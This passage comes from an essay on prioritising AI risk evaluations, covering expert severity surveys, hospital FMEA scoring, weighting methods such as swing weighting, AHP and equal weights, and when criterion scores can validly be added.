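The mean severities are practically the same. Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, whereas assuming pragmatic mitigations lowers the mean for a typical risk by 0.44. The intervals for catastrophic harm all overlap too, although those for dangerous capabilities and false information barely do. The intervals show how much the result might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but they would be just as narrow if all the experts were wrong in the same direction.

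The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and above 5% for all 24 even with mitigations. A 10% cut-off would therefore remove few risks from an evaluator's list. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes in the anchors could move a risk above or below it.

The assumption about mitigations can also change the order of the risks. With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics (a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems) falls to 7%, while environmental harm, which isn't among the top five under business as usual, remains at 12%. An evaluator who expects companies and governments to act should use the figures that assume mitigations. But environmental harm had the fewest raters, all of whom had named it as an area of their expertise.

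### Getting more from the same answers

Saeri and colleagues calculated mean severity by multiplying each level's number by its probability and summing the results, which again treats the steps between levels as equal. Averaging also loses information. In the table, dangerous capabilities and false information differ by 0.05 in mean severity, but catastrophe is 1.7 times as likely for dangerous capabilities.

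A team can do better, because the study's data are public and contain the full spread of probabilities. It can decide for itself how bad each level is and calculate

s = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + p₄u₄ + p₅u₅

where *p* is the probability of each level and *u* is how bad the team judges that level to be, from 0 to 100.

In an invented example, experts give the five severity levels 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20% for one risk, and 0%, 0%, 60%, 35% and 5% for another. The mean severity is 3.45 for both. If the team values the levels at 0, 1, 5, 30 and 100, the first risk scores 30.65 and the second 18.5. Another team might choose different values and get a different gap, but it would have to defend those values openly.

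The result already includes likelihood, because the experts spread their points according to how probable each level was. A team that used it as a severity score and then scored likelihood separately would count likelihood twice.

### What the study can tell an evaluator

The ranking is most useful as a rough sorting of harms. It supports treating dangerous capabilities and weapons as serious candidates for early evaluation, but gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The two categories also overlap, since an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

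It is much less useful for choosing a particular test. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is too broad for any single evaluation, ranging from a state's autonomous weapons programme to a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf tool. Two of the top five, competitive dynamics and power centralisation, are largely about companies, states and markets, so testing a model would reveal little about them.

The experts didn't say how easy any of the risks would be to reduce, or what the costs and side effects of possible remedies would be. Saeri and colleagues list these omissions among the study's limits. The scenarios don't show how tractable a risk is either, because a large fall in severity under mitigations could mean that experts think the risk is tractable, that efforts are already under way, or merely that a high figure has more room to drop. The study also doesn't cover existing tests or what anyone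 would do with a new result.

The participants were not a random sample either. Some had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Of those whose region is known, 79% were from Europe or North America. The participants were also specialists, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. This could change the ranking if some groups exaggerated more than others, which is possible because a different group rated each risk and some fields may attract more alarmed people.

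Anchors at the same level may not be equivalent either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which shares a level with one million deaths, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They also suspect that people find it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a gradual social change, which would raise the scores of security risks.

The severity scale may underrate overreliance on AI. This risk ranked 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations: people may have been reacting to well-known risks outside their own field, or they may care about things that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second seems likely to be at least part of the reason, because the study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties,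 and none of the ten kinds of harm on the scale directly covers either. A team considering an evaluation for emotional dependence shouldn't rely on the 20th-place severity ranking without adding an anchor for that kind of harm to the scale.

The answers are also more than a year old. For fast-moving risks such as cyberattacks, a team would benefit from asking a few experts again, with narrower questions about the AI abilities it could test.

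### What happened when hospitals multiplied ratings

Hospitals have long used a simpler kind of expert scoring called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which they borrowed from aerospace and car making. A team maps a process step by step, lists what could go wrong, and rates each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it would be to detect, usually from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first. In *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees*, Roberts, Remy and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 22 equipment incidents at a medical school's simulation centre.

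*Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology as a tool to reduce patient hazards* describes how one hospital used FMEA when it changed its policy on potassium chloride solutions. The team worried that doctors would have only three concentrations to choose from, and rated this problem 9 for frequency, 5 for severity and 9 for detection, for a product of 405. It rated the arrival of unfamiliar solutions 10, 5 and 3, for a product of 150. The cut-off for action was 300, so only the first problem got attention, almost entirely because of its higher detection rating.

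A cut-off like this is sensitive to small disagreements. If the team had rated the first problem one point lower for both frequency and severity, the product would have been 8 × 4 × 9 = 288, and the problem would have fallen below the cut-off.

Hospitals use different thresholds for a high-risk failure, and even different rating scales. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods in Pediatric and Adolescent Hospital Care*, a review of studies in children's care, lists thresholds of 65, 150 and 212.5. The study with the threshold of 65 rated severity only up to 5. It gave incomplete hand-washing a risk priority number of 127, which is prime and so can't be the product of three whole-number ratings of 10 or less. The team presumably averaged its members' ratings at some point, so the score has the problems of averaging as well as those of multiplication.

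*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) tested whether the method's results were valid at a British hospital trust. Two multidisciplinary teams each analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the teams' process maps with observations of the work, showed the teams' findings to other health professionals, and checked those findings against the trust's database of reported incidents.

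The maps were accurate, but the lists of failures were incomplete. Other professionals named failures that the teams had missed, and both teams left out omitted doses, the type of failure that staff reported most often to the database. Shebl and colleagues concluded that multiplying the three ratings was mathematically flawed and that hospitals should not set priorities by FMEA alone. In an earlier study of reliability, the same researchers had found that two teams working separately described the same process similarly but identified largely different failures and scored them differently.

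The result comes from only two teams in one trust. But hospital staff analysing a familiar process have more evidence to draw on than people judging an emerging AI risk, so the result is, if anything, more worrying for evaluators. Evaluators can copy the checks with modest effort by having two panels score the same proposals separately and comparing the high scores with reported AI incidents. The comparison with incidents will be weak for harms that haven't happened yet.

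### How far researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides closer evidence on how well experts judge proposals for AI safety work. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged 135 research proposals that an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1, for typical AI output, to 5, for something a full-time safety researcher might have proposed. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

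Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, agreement with researchers outside their discussion pair rose to 68%. Discussion alone doesn't explain the improvement, because agreement across all confidence levels was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before.

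Baig and colleagues built their benchmark only from pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Agreement on these 92 pairs was about 77%. Because these were the clearer cases, a team choosing between two good proposals should expect less agreement. In the worked example, cyberattack assistance and emotional dependence ended up two points apart out of 100, and a different panel could easily have reversed their order.

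The researchers also had only 90 minutes before the discussion for five questions with three proposals each, or about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. More time might well help with some of the disagreements, because in 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work.

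Other disagreements were harder to resolve. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they valued importance, tractability and novelty differently, or disagreed about how to combine them. Scoring each criterion separately would at least show which kind of disagreement a panel has. If two people give a proposal the same scores but still disagree about its rank, they need to discuss the weights.

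### Whether AI models can do the scoring

An AI model could score hundreds of proposals in an afternoon. Baig and colleagues tested whether such scores would be any good by asking models which proposal in each of the 92 pairs the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

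Fable 5's accuracy rose with longer reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It also reached 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though this was measured on only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' judgements, moving the stated probability by as much as 25 points.

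Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The benchmark measures agreement with particular people, so a low score doesn't prove that a model has poor judgement. One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferred answers, so a model could lose many points by disagreeing with that person. But a team that wants to use a model in place of its experts needs the model to agree with them, and on this evidence the team can't rely on it to do so.

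Researchers can also judge a model by how well its experiments turn out, instead of by whether it agrees with people. *TasteVal* (2026) does this to compare AI systems with 24 human experts. At least two experts attempt each research task, with the same coding agent and the same limits on time and computing power, and the best human attempt is the standard for comparison. The experts first spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field, and they may not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Someone choosing which evaluation to build can't judge the options this way, because the results come only after the choice.

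*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. Soundness is only part of what an evaluator needs to judge, because the biology quiz could have a flawless method and still produce no new information.

For now, a team can use models to find existing tests and to catch misreadings before the experts vote. If the team also wants a model to score proposals, it can first try the model on a batch that its experts have already scored. It can also show the model each pair in both orders to check whether the order changes its answers.

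## Finding the weights

In the worked example, severity has a weight of 0.4 and each of the other three criteria has 0.2. In an additive model, a weight applies to a move between two stated levels of a criterion, so people can't give a sensible weight until they know the levels. For the same reason, these weights don't mean that severity itself is twice as important as likelihood.

### What a weight means

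Marsh, Sculpher and colleagues (2018) give a medical example in their commentary *The use of MCDA in HTA*. In it, the share of patients who respond to a drug can range from 10% to 90% and has a weight of 0.5. The yearly risk of a serious side effect can range from 50% down to zero and has a weight of 0.25. Raising the response rate from 10% to 90% is therefore worth twice as much as cutting the risk from 50% to zero.

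Response has twice the weight of risk, but if value rises evenly along both scales, a percentage point of response is worth only 1.25 times as much as a point of risk (0.5/80 = 0.00625 versus 0.25/50 = 0.005). People with these weights would therefore accept up to 1.25 points of extra risk for each extra point of response. If the drugs being compared had response rates of only 40% to 50%, and the team reset the scale to that range, the same people should give response a much smaller weight.

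The most common mistake is to ask people how important each criterion is from its name alone. The Government Analysis Function calls this "simple weighting" and says it is not valid. In its example, safety may get a very high weight because everyone thinks safety matters, even when the options hardly differ on it. An AI team could easily make the same mistake with severity. If every proposal on its list concerned a harm of roughly the same size, severity should have little influence on the choice, even if all the harms were grave.

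### Swing weighting

Swing weighting avoids this mistake by asking about the move, or swing, from the worst level of a criterion to the best. For severity, the "best" level is the gravest harm, because the worse a harm is, the stronger the case for testing for it. Suppose the team's severity scale runs from no harm to harm it considers as bad as 100,000 deaths, and its other three scales run from a zero to a 100% chance. It could then get its weights in five steps:

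1. Everyone imagines a proposal at the worst level on all four criteria.
2. They each say which single criterion they would most like to raise to its best level. They choose severity, so that swing gets 100 points.
3. They rank the other swings. The Government Analysis Function recommends ranking before rating because people's rankings tend to be more repeatable than their numbers.
4. They rate each remaining swing against the first. The team decides that each is worth half as much, or 50 points.
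5. The team divides each number by the total of 250, which gives 100/250 = 0.4 for severity and 50/250 = 0.2 for each of the others.

The team should then check that people accept what their answers imply. If the severity swing is rated at 100 points, two swings rated at 50 should together be worth as much. If someone would still much prefer the severity swing, the ratings are wrong and the team should ask again. Someone may also object that a grave harm with no chance of happening isn't worth testing for. That objection is about whether the criteria can be added together at all, so it can't be resolved by improving the weights.

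Suppose that next year's proposals all concern smaller harms, so the team cuts its severity scale to a fifth of its length, with a top level as bad as 20,000 deaths. If the team values each death equally, the swing in severity is worth a fifth of what it was, or 20 points. The total falls to 170. Although the team's view of how bad a death is hasn't changed, the weight of severity falls to 20/170, or about 0.12, and the weight of each other criterion rises to 50/170, or about 0.29.

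An example shows why the weight on severity has to fall. On the old scale, a harm as bad as 10,000 deaths scores 10 and contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4 points to the total, as much as 20 points on likelihood. On the new scale, the same harm scores 50 and, with the new weights, contributes about 5.9 points, which is again as much as 20 points on likelihood. If the team had kept the old weights with the new scale, it would have overvalued severity fivefold, because the harm would have contributed 20 points, as much as going from no chance of harm to certainty.

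A team choosing only once can take its ranges from the proposals on its list, but it must ask for the weights again if a late proposal falls outside a range. An institute that chooses every year may prefer fixed ranges that cover anything it is likely to see. The ISPOR task force's second report warns against ranges that go beyond people's experience, because they make weights harder to give. This is a problem for AI risks, since a severity scale that ended in human extinction would cover every case, but few people could say what half of that swing was worth.

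### Three other ways to ask

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) asks people to compare criteria two at a time, saying which matters more and by how much on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Four criteria make six pairs, and *n* criteria make n(n − 1)/2. If someone says that severity matters twice as much as each of the other three, and that those three matter equally, the weights are again 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Real answers are seldom this consistent. A person might say that severity matters twice as much as likelihood, and likelihood three times as much as the chance of changing a decision. Severity should then matter six times as much as the chance of changing a decision, but the person might answer four. Software finds the weights that best fit all the answers and measures how inconsistent they were, which is a useful warning that someone was tired or confused.

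The AHP has several drawbacks. People usually compare the criteria by name, before anyone has set the ranges. The 9-point scale also limits how large a weight can be. If one of four criteria is rated 9 against each of the other three, and those three are rated equal, its weight is at most 9/(9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. With ten criteria, the limit is 0.5. If the team also uses the AHP to score the options, adding a new option can reverse the ranking of the existing ones.

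A discrete choice experiment never asks about criteria directly. Respondents see two or more complete options, described by their levels on every criterion, and pick the one they prefer. After many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much each criterion influenced them. In the usual version for two options, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

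where V is the sum of each criterion's level multiplied by a coefficient that the model estimates. Suppose respondents' choices imply that V rises by 0.2 for every 10,000 deaths' worth of severity and by 0.1 for every 10 percentage points in the chance of changing a decision. Proposal A concerns a harm as bad as 50,000 deaths and has a 30% chance of changing a decision, so V(A) = 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3. Proposal B has 20,000 and 60%, so V(B) = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. If they are alike in other respects, the model predicts that about 57% of people will choose A. Over the full ranges, severity can add 2.0 to V and the chance of changing a decision can add 1.0, so the first weight is twice the second, as in the worked example.

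People find choosing between options easier than giving numbers, but they must keep every criterion in mind at once. Most such experiments in health care use only four or five criteria. Estimating the weights also takes many answers, so the method suits a survey of the public better than a team of six. In the 2023 exercise, 1,000 Americans also chose between pairs of statements about AI safety, but the statements didn't describe options on a common set of criteria, so nobody could work out weights from the answers.

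Direct rating is the quickest method and takes minutes. People rate the importance of each criterion, often from 1 to 5, or divide 100 points among the criteria. The resulting weights tend to be similar, and they usually don't account for the range of scores on each criterion.

| Method | What each person does | Answers for 4 criteria | Answers for 14 criteria | Uses stated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
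| Swing weighting | Ranks the swings, then rates them | A ranking and 3 ratings | A ranking and 13 ratings | Yes |
| AHP | Compares criteria in pairs | 6 comparisons | 91 comparisons | Usually not |
| Discrete choice experiment | Chooses between whole options | A series of choices | More criteria than most designs can handle | Yes |
| Direct rating | Rates each criterion | 4 ratings | 14 ratings | Usually not |

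For a small team of evaluators, swing weighting is the best of the four, because it takes account of ranges and requires few answers.

### What happens without ranges

Health researchers have often used the other methods. Among the 46 applications that Oliveira and colleagues reviewed, 12 used the AHP, nine used numerical swing weighting and 12 used rating scales or a 100-point budget. Only 35% fully met the reviewers' standard of tying weights to stated reference levels and explaining the choice of levels. An earlier review, cited by Marsh and colleagues, similarly found that half of the health MCDAs that reported how they got their weights had used methods that ignored the range of consequences.

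A German appraisal of a heart sensor, which used a well-known set of 14 criteria called EVIDEM, illustrates the effect. Participants rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5 before seeing the details of the treatment. The weights ran from 0.057 for the effect on the budget to 0.086 for improved effectiveness; equal weights would have been 0.071 each. Improved safety got 0.070, slightly more than the 0.067 for "type of medical service", a criterion that runs from minor symptom relief to a cure. Taken literally, these weights imply that the participants would prefer a treatment that relieved symptoms very safely to one that cured the disease less safely.

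Marsh and colleagues doubt that they would, but add that nobody can prove the weights wrong, because the criteria don't specify how severe the disease is or how bad the side effects are. An evaluator who asked colleagues to rate "severity" and "feasibility" from 1 to 5 would likewise get weights that looked reasonable but that nobody could check.

An example from energy planning is easier to check because one criterion was money. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, cite a study of wind farms in which the options differed by one point on a 10-point scale of public acceptance and by €117 million in investment costs. One participant gave the difference in acceptance seven times the weight of the difference in cost. If the participant meant those weights, one point of acceptance was worth about €820 million to them.

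Stating the ranges only partly solves the problem. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports experiments in which people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed. A team that shortens its severity scale to a fifth of its original range should therefore expect people to leave the weight too high. It may do better to calculate the new weight and ask those people whether they accept it.

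### How the list of criteria affects the weights

The weights people give also depend on how finely the criteria are divided. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives split into three, four, five or six parts. The objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight in total. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less with those that derived weights from judgements of whole options.

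A likely explanation is that people start by sharing the weight equally and then don't adjust enough. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) uses a model based on this idea to estimate the bias and correct for it. In the worked example, an equal share for severity would be one quarter. Dividing severity into deaths, economic damage and political damage would make six criteria, and equal shares would then give severity a total of one half, even if its three parts didn't overlap. Whoever writes the list can therefore shift the weights without intending to. Telling people about the bias may not be enough to prevent it, since Marttunen and colleagues report that some experiments found it even among participants instructed to avoid it.

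The effect can run the other way when people weight the main headings first and then divide each heading's weight among its parts. Marttunen and colleagues looked for this in 230 sets of weights from 61 real environmental and energy decisions. Where headings had different numbers of parts, they compared the heading with the most parts to the one with the fewest. In 71% of 103 sets of weights, the parts of the smallest heading had the higher average weight. They call this the asymmetry bias. Suppose one heading has two parts and another has five, and all seven matter equally. The second heading should get 2.5 times the weight of the first. If people give the two headings equal weight, each part of the first gets 0.25 and each part of the second only 0.1.

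These real cases can't prove that anyone's weights were wrong, since participants may have cared more about the criteria in the small branches. The experimental results are also mixed. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out that averages over large groups don't describe individuals and tend to drift towards equal weights. A later experiment, reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting a criterion could either raise or lower its weight. The researchers suggested that people's numbers mostly reflect the order in which they rank the criteria, and only partly how strongly they feel. Marttunen and colleagues also found no general tendency towards equal weights in practice. The highest-weighted main objective averaged 0.43 and the lowest 0.15. A team can test its own list by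 weighting the criteria once as separate items and once under headings, then discussing any large differences.

The choice of method matters too, particularly in small groups. In *Does technique matter* (van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues, 2014), 60 Dutch and Canadian students weighted the 14 EVIDEM criteria twice, once on a 5-point scale and once by another method, such as ranking or paired comparison. The group averages from the two methods agreed well (correlations of 0.71 to 0.97), but each student's own two sets of weights agreed much less (average correlations of 0.43 to 0.66). The researchers then applied the weights to a treatment that an earlier study had scored. Its average value was 45% to 47% of the maximum under every method, but individual students' weights from paired comparison gave values from 38% to 59%.

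van Til and colleagues conclude that the method hardly matters for group decisions. That may be too reassuring for AI evaluators, because their panels may have only five or six members, too few for individual quirks to cancel out reliably. All the methods in the study also asked about importance without stating ranges, so they could agree with one another and still give the wrong weights.

### Whether equal weights would do

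Because weights can go wrong in so many ways, a team might reasonably give every criterion the same weight and spend the time on something else. The psychologist Dawes (1979) made the classic case for this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He found that simple sums with equal weights often predicted better than expert judgement. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells one of Dawes's examples, which subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued.

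A study at the University of Illinois provides stronger evidence. Eighty students tried to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding up the ten measures with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. Regression weights estimated from part of the data gave 0.57 on the rest.

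Estimated weights did worse because the sample was too small to estimate them accurately. Dawes says that a regression needs 15 or 20 cases for each measure before its weights reliably beat equal ones. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients with 11 measures each, the estimated weights did predict better, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights. AI evaluators have far fewer than 15 past choices with known outcomes per criterion, which seems to favour equal weights.

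Dawes's argument has conditions, however. The scales must be comparable, so he first converts every measure to a common spread. People must know in which direction each measure points. The measures also shouldn't be negatively correlated, meaning that options that do well on one shouldn't tend to do badly on another. To see why, take two criteria *X* and *Y* with the same spread and a correlation of *r*. One person gives *Y* twice the weight of *X*, and another does the opposite. The correlation between their totals is

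(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

If *X* and *Y* are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the totals have a correlation of 0.8, so the two people will mostly agree. The correlation between totals drops to 0.5 if *r* is −0.5, and to zero if *r* is −0.8.

Shortlists tend to fail this condition. Once a team has dropped every proposal that is worse than another in all respects, each remaining proposal is better than its rivals in some ways and worse in others. In the worked example, severity and the chance of changing a decision have a correlation of −0.97, because the quiz and the cyberattack evaluation concern the gravest harms but are the least likely to change a decision. With equal weights, emotional dependence comes first with 72.5 points, the quiz and cyberattack assistance tie at 65, and manipulation gets 60. The quiz came first with the original weights, so the choice of weights determines which test the team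 builds.

Equal weights also imply that moving from 0 to 100 is worth the same on every criterion, which is a strong claim about ranges that nobody has considered. They make splitting worse too, because dividing a criterion in two doubles its influence. An evaluator's weights reflect what people want, so no later result can show that they are right, whereas Dawes could check his predictions against actual grades.

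Equal weights can still help people who can't agree. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker, but civil liberties groups objected that these caused worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers suggested weighting them equally. This led to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them seriously. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

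The equal weights were only part of the reason for the improvement. The old bullet was worse on both counts, so any sensible weights would have favoured the new one. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have picked one of those eight. The biggest gain came from separating what people wanted from what the bullets did.

AI evaluators can therefore reasonably use equal weights to cut a long list to a short one, provided that the criteria aren't strongly negatively correlated. For the final choice, an hour of swing weighting is worth the effort. If the same proposal ranks first with both sets of weights, the team doesn't need to agree on which set to use.

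### Whose weights should count

The Denver researchers gave the experts and the policymakers different jobs, and the Government Analysis Function recommends the same division. Subject experts advise on how well each option performs and shouldn't express preferences in that role. A separate group of "decision stakeholders" gives the weights, though one person may belong to both groups. On an AI team, a biologist can judge whether a laboratory study would produce a valid result within a year, but that expertise gives them no special right to decide how many cases of emotional dependence are as bad as one death.

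The people who happen to be available often supply the weights. In the 61 decisions that Marttunen and colleagues studied, stakeholders gave the weights in 33 cases, experts in 17, the researchers themselves in six, and policymakers or other decision makers in only three. In studies with both environmental and economic objectives, the environmental ones got an average weight of 0.38 and the economic ones 0.22. Marttunen and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect who took part, since many participants cared especially about the environment and few would have had to pay for the project. A panel of AI safety researchers could favour catastrophic risks for a similar reason.

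But different groups sometimes agree. Iskrov, Miteva-Katrandzhieva and Stefanov (2016), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessment and Appraisal of Orphan Drugs*, surveyed 143 doctors, patient representatives, health officials and drug company executives in Bulgaria about paying for treatments for rare diseases. Participants divided 100 points among three sets of criteria. On average they gave 44 to criteria about the treatment, 32 to those about the disease and 24 to those about public health, and the four groups did not differ significantly. They did differ on narrower questions. Officials gave significantly more weight to saving lives than the others did. Officials also scored acute life-threatening conditions as more severe than chronic ones, whereas doctors and executives did the reverse. Iskrov and colleagues asked about reimbursement in general, so the groups might not agree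 when choosing between specific drugs.

When people disagree about the weights, a team can try to agree on one set, average the separate sets or report them side by side. Averaging is easy but can hide a complete disagreement. Suppose half of a panel gives severity a weight of 0.7 and the other three criteria 0.1 each, while the other half gives severity 0.1 and the others 0.3 each. The averages are 0.4 for severity and 0.2 for each of the others, which are the weights in the worked example, although nobody on the panel chose them.

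| Evaluation | Severity at 0.7 | Severity at 0.1 | Average weights (severity at 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack assistance | 74 | 62 | 68 |
| Manipulation | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Emotional dependence | 53 | 79 | 66 |
| Biology quiz | 86 | 58 | 72 |

Half the panel ranks emotional dependence first, and the other half ranks it last. The average column, which matches no panelist's own weights, has it third, two points behind cyberattack assistance, and doesn't show that anyone feels strongly about it.

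Developers, governments, specialists and the public each have some claim to set the weights. A developer can act on a result directly and may fairly use its own weights for its own budget. But it has a commercial interest in which risks get attention, so outsiders have little reason to adopt its weights. A government institute spends public money and has to answer for its choices, which gives its officials a better claim to decide on everyone's behalf. Specialists may understand the swings best and can explain them to whoever sets the weights. The public would suffer many of the harms, but most people have never thought about how much a 20-point rise in the chance of changing a release decision is worth.

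The public can still contribute on questions about values. An institute could use a discrete choice experiment to learn how a representative sample would trade deaths against lasting damage to elections or to people's relationships, and leave the feasibility of tests to the evaluators. The task force warns that a single workshop may not represent everyone, because preferences differ within groups of patients as well as between patients and experts. Officials at a public institute could probably best defend their weights if they set them after seeing such a survey and published the ranking under the public's weights next to their own ranking.

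## When scores can be added up

Scores can be added up only if the criteria are preferentially independent, and the four criteria in the worked example are not. During swing weighting, someone may object that a grave harm isn't worth testing for if it can't happen. Changing the weights won't answer this objection, because an additive model includes points for severity however unlikely the harm is.

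### The condition and how to check it

Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, describe the central question in such decisions as how much of one objective someone would give up for a fixed gain on another. Preferential independence means that the answer doesn't depend on anything else about the options.

A group of criteria is preferentially independent if, when two options differ only on those criteria, people's preference between them doesn't depend on the levels they share on the other criteria. If this holds for every possible group, the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) restates the main theorem from Keeney and Raiffa's textbook: with three or more criteria, an additive formula can represent people's preferences if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent.

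It is easy to see why the formula needs the condition. The difference between the totals of two options *a* and *b* is

V(a) − V(b) = Σ wᵢ (vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b))

If two options have the same level on a criterion, that criterion adds nothing to the difference between their total scores. An additive model therefore ranks them in the same order, with the same gap, whether the shared level is excellent or terrible.

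Suppose two proposals have the same likelihood and the same chance of changing a decision. The first scores 80 for severity and 40 for the chance of a valid test, and the second scores 40 and 90. With the weights from the worked example, the first leads by 40 points to 34 on those two criteria. If neither result could change any decision, the team would have no reason to build either test, but the first proposal would still lead by six points, and no choice of weights can fix this problem.

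A team can check its own criteria in about an hour:

1. Choose one criterion, such as severity, and pair it with each of the others in turn.
2. For each pair, describe two proposals that differ only on those two criteria and are hard to choose between.
3. Set the remaining criteria to their best levels for both proposals, and ask which proposal people prefer.
4. Set the remaining criteria to their worst levels and ask again.

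If the preference reverses or disappears, the criteria fail the test. Four criteria require testing only three pairs, and 14 require 13, because of a theorem by the economist Gorman that Keeney (1976) builds on in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*. If two overlapping groups of criteria each pass, so do their union, their overlap and the parts that don't overlap. Pairing severity with each other criterion therefore covers every group. Because the team has tried only a few levels, passing doesn't prove that the scores can be added, but one clear failure is enough to rule it out.

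*Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a real check of this kind. In 1972, Woodward-Clyde, an American engineering consultancy, drew up 12 criteria for its long-term success and assumed that it could add up the scores on them. When Keeney and one of the firm's vice-presidents went through the criteria in pairs, most seemed independent, but they found three exceptions. One involved the ability to attract investment from shareholders. The planning committee dropped this criterion after deciding that retained earnings and staff pay already covered it.

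### Why ratings need a stronger condition

Preferential independence concerns only which option people prefer. Scores from 0 to 100 also measure how much they prefer it, so adding the scores requires a further condition, which Smith and Dyer call difference independence. Under this condition, an improvement on one criterion is worth the same amount whatever the levels of the other criteria.

The worked example fails this condition even without any zeros. Raising a proposal's severity score from 40 to 80 adds 16 points to its total, whether the result has a 10% or an 80% chance of changing a decision. But the rise should matter eight times as much at 80% as at 10%. People might still choose the same proposal in both cases, and so pass the earlier check.

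In Smith and Dyer's example, someone values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a measure of consumption. This person's preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence, so an additive formula for them must exist. It is the sum of the logarithms of these three factors, since log(*xy*) = log *x* + log *y*. The right scores for this formula are hard to get. The quality of life that should score halfway between 0.2 and 1 is about 0.45, because this person would give up the same 40 years out of 50 to go from 0.2 to 0.45 as to go from 0.45 to 1. Most people, if asked for the halfway point, would say 0.6.

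Hardly anyone asks for scores that way. Smith and Dyer know of only one application that used the full procedure, and they suspect that even its participants answered the easier question. Almost every team that rates options directly therefore assumes difference independence, usually without mentioning it.

Health guidance usually says that how much one criterion matters should not depend on the others, which covers both conditions. To check the stronger condition, a team can ask how many weeks of work it would spend to raise a proposal's severity score from 40 to 80, first if the result had a 10% chance of changing a decision and then if it had an 80% chance. If the answers differ, the team shouldn't add the scores.

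Some theorists distrust questions about how strongly people prefer one thing to another. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Machina, who wrote in 1981 that he would respond to such a question "by asking what it meant". Asking about weeks of work or money makes the question more concrete, but anyone who values each criterion separately and adds up the values still assumes that the value of one doesn't depend on the level of another.

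### Useless treatments with high scores

Health researchers have shown that a total can mislead badly when the condition for adding scores fails. In the EVIDEM appraisal of a heart sensor, the weights for all criteria except improved effectiveness sum to 0.914. Marsh and colleagues point out that a placebo with no benefit could therefore score 0.914 out of 1 if it did perfectly on every other criterion.

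This is an upper limit, and a real placebo would probably score lower. Marsh and colleagues concede that a useless treatment might also do badly on related criteria, such as patients' own reports of their health. But a well-tolerated placebo for a severe disease could still outscore an effective treatment for a milder disease if that treatment had minor safety risks.

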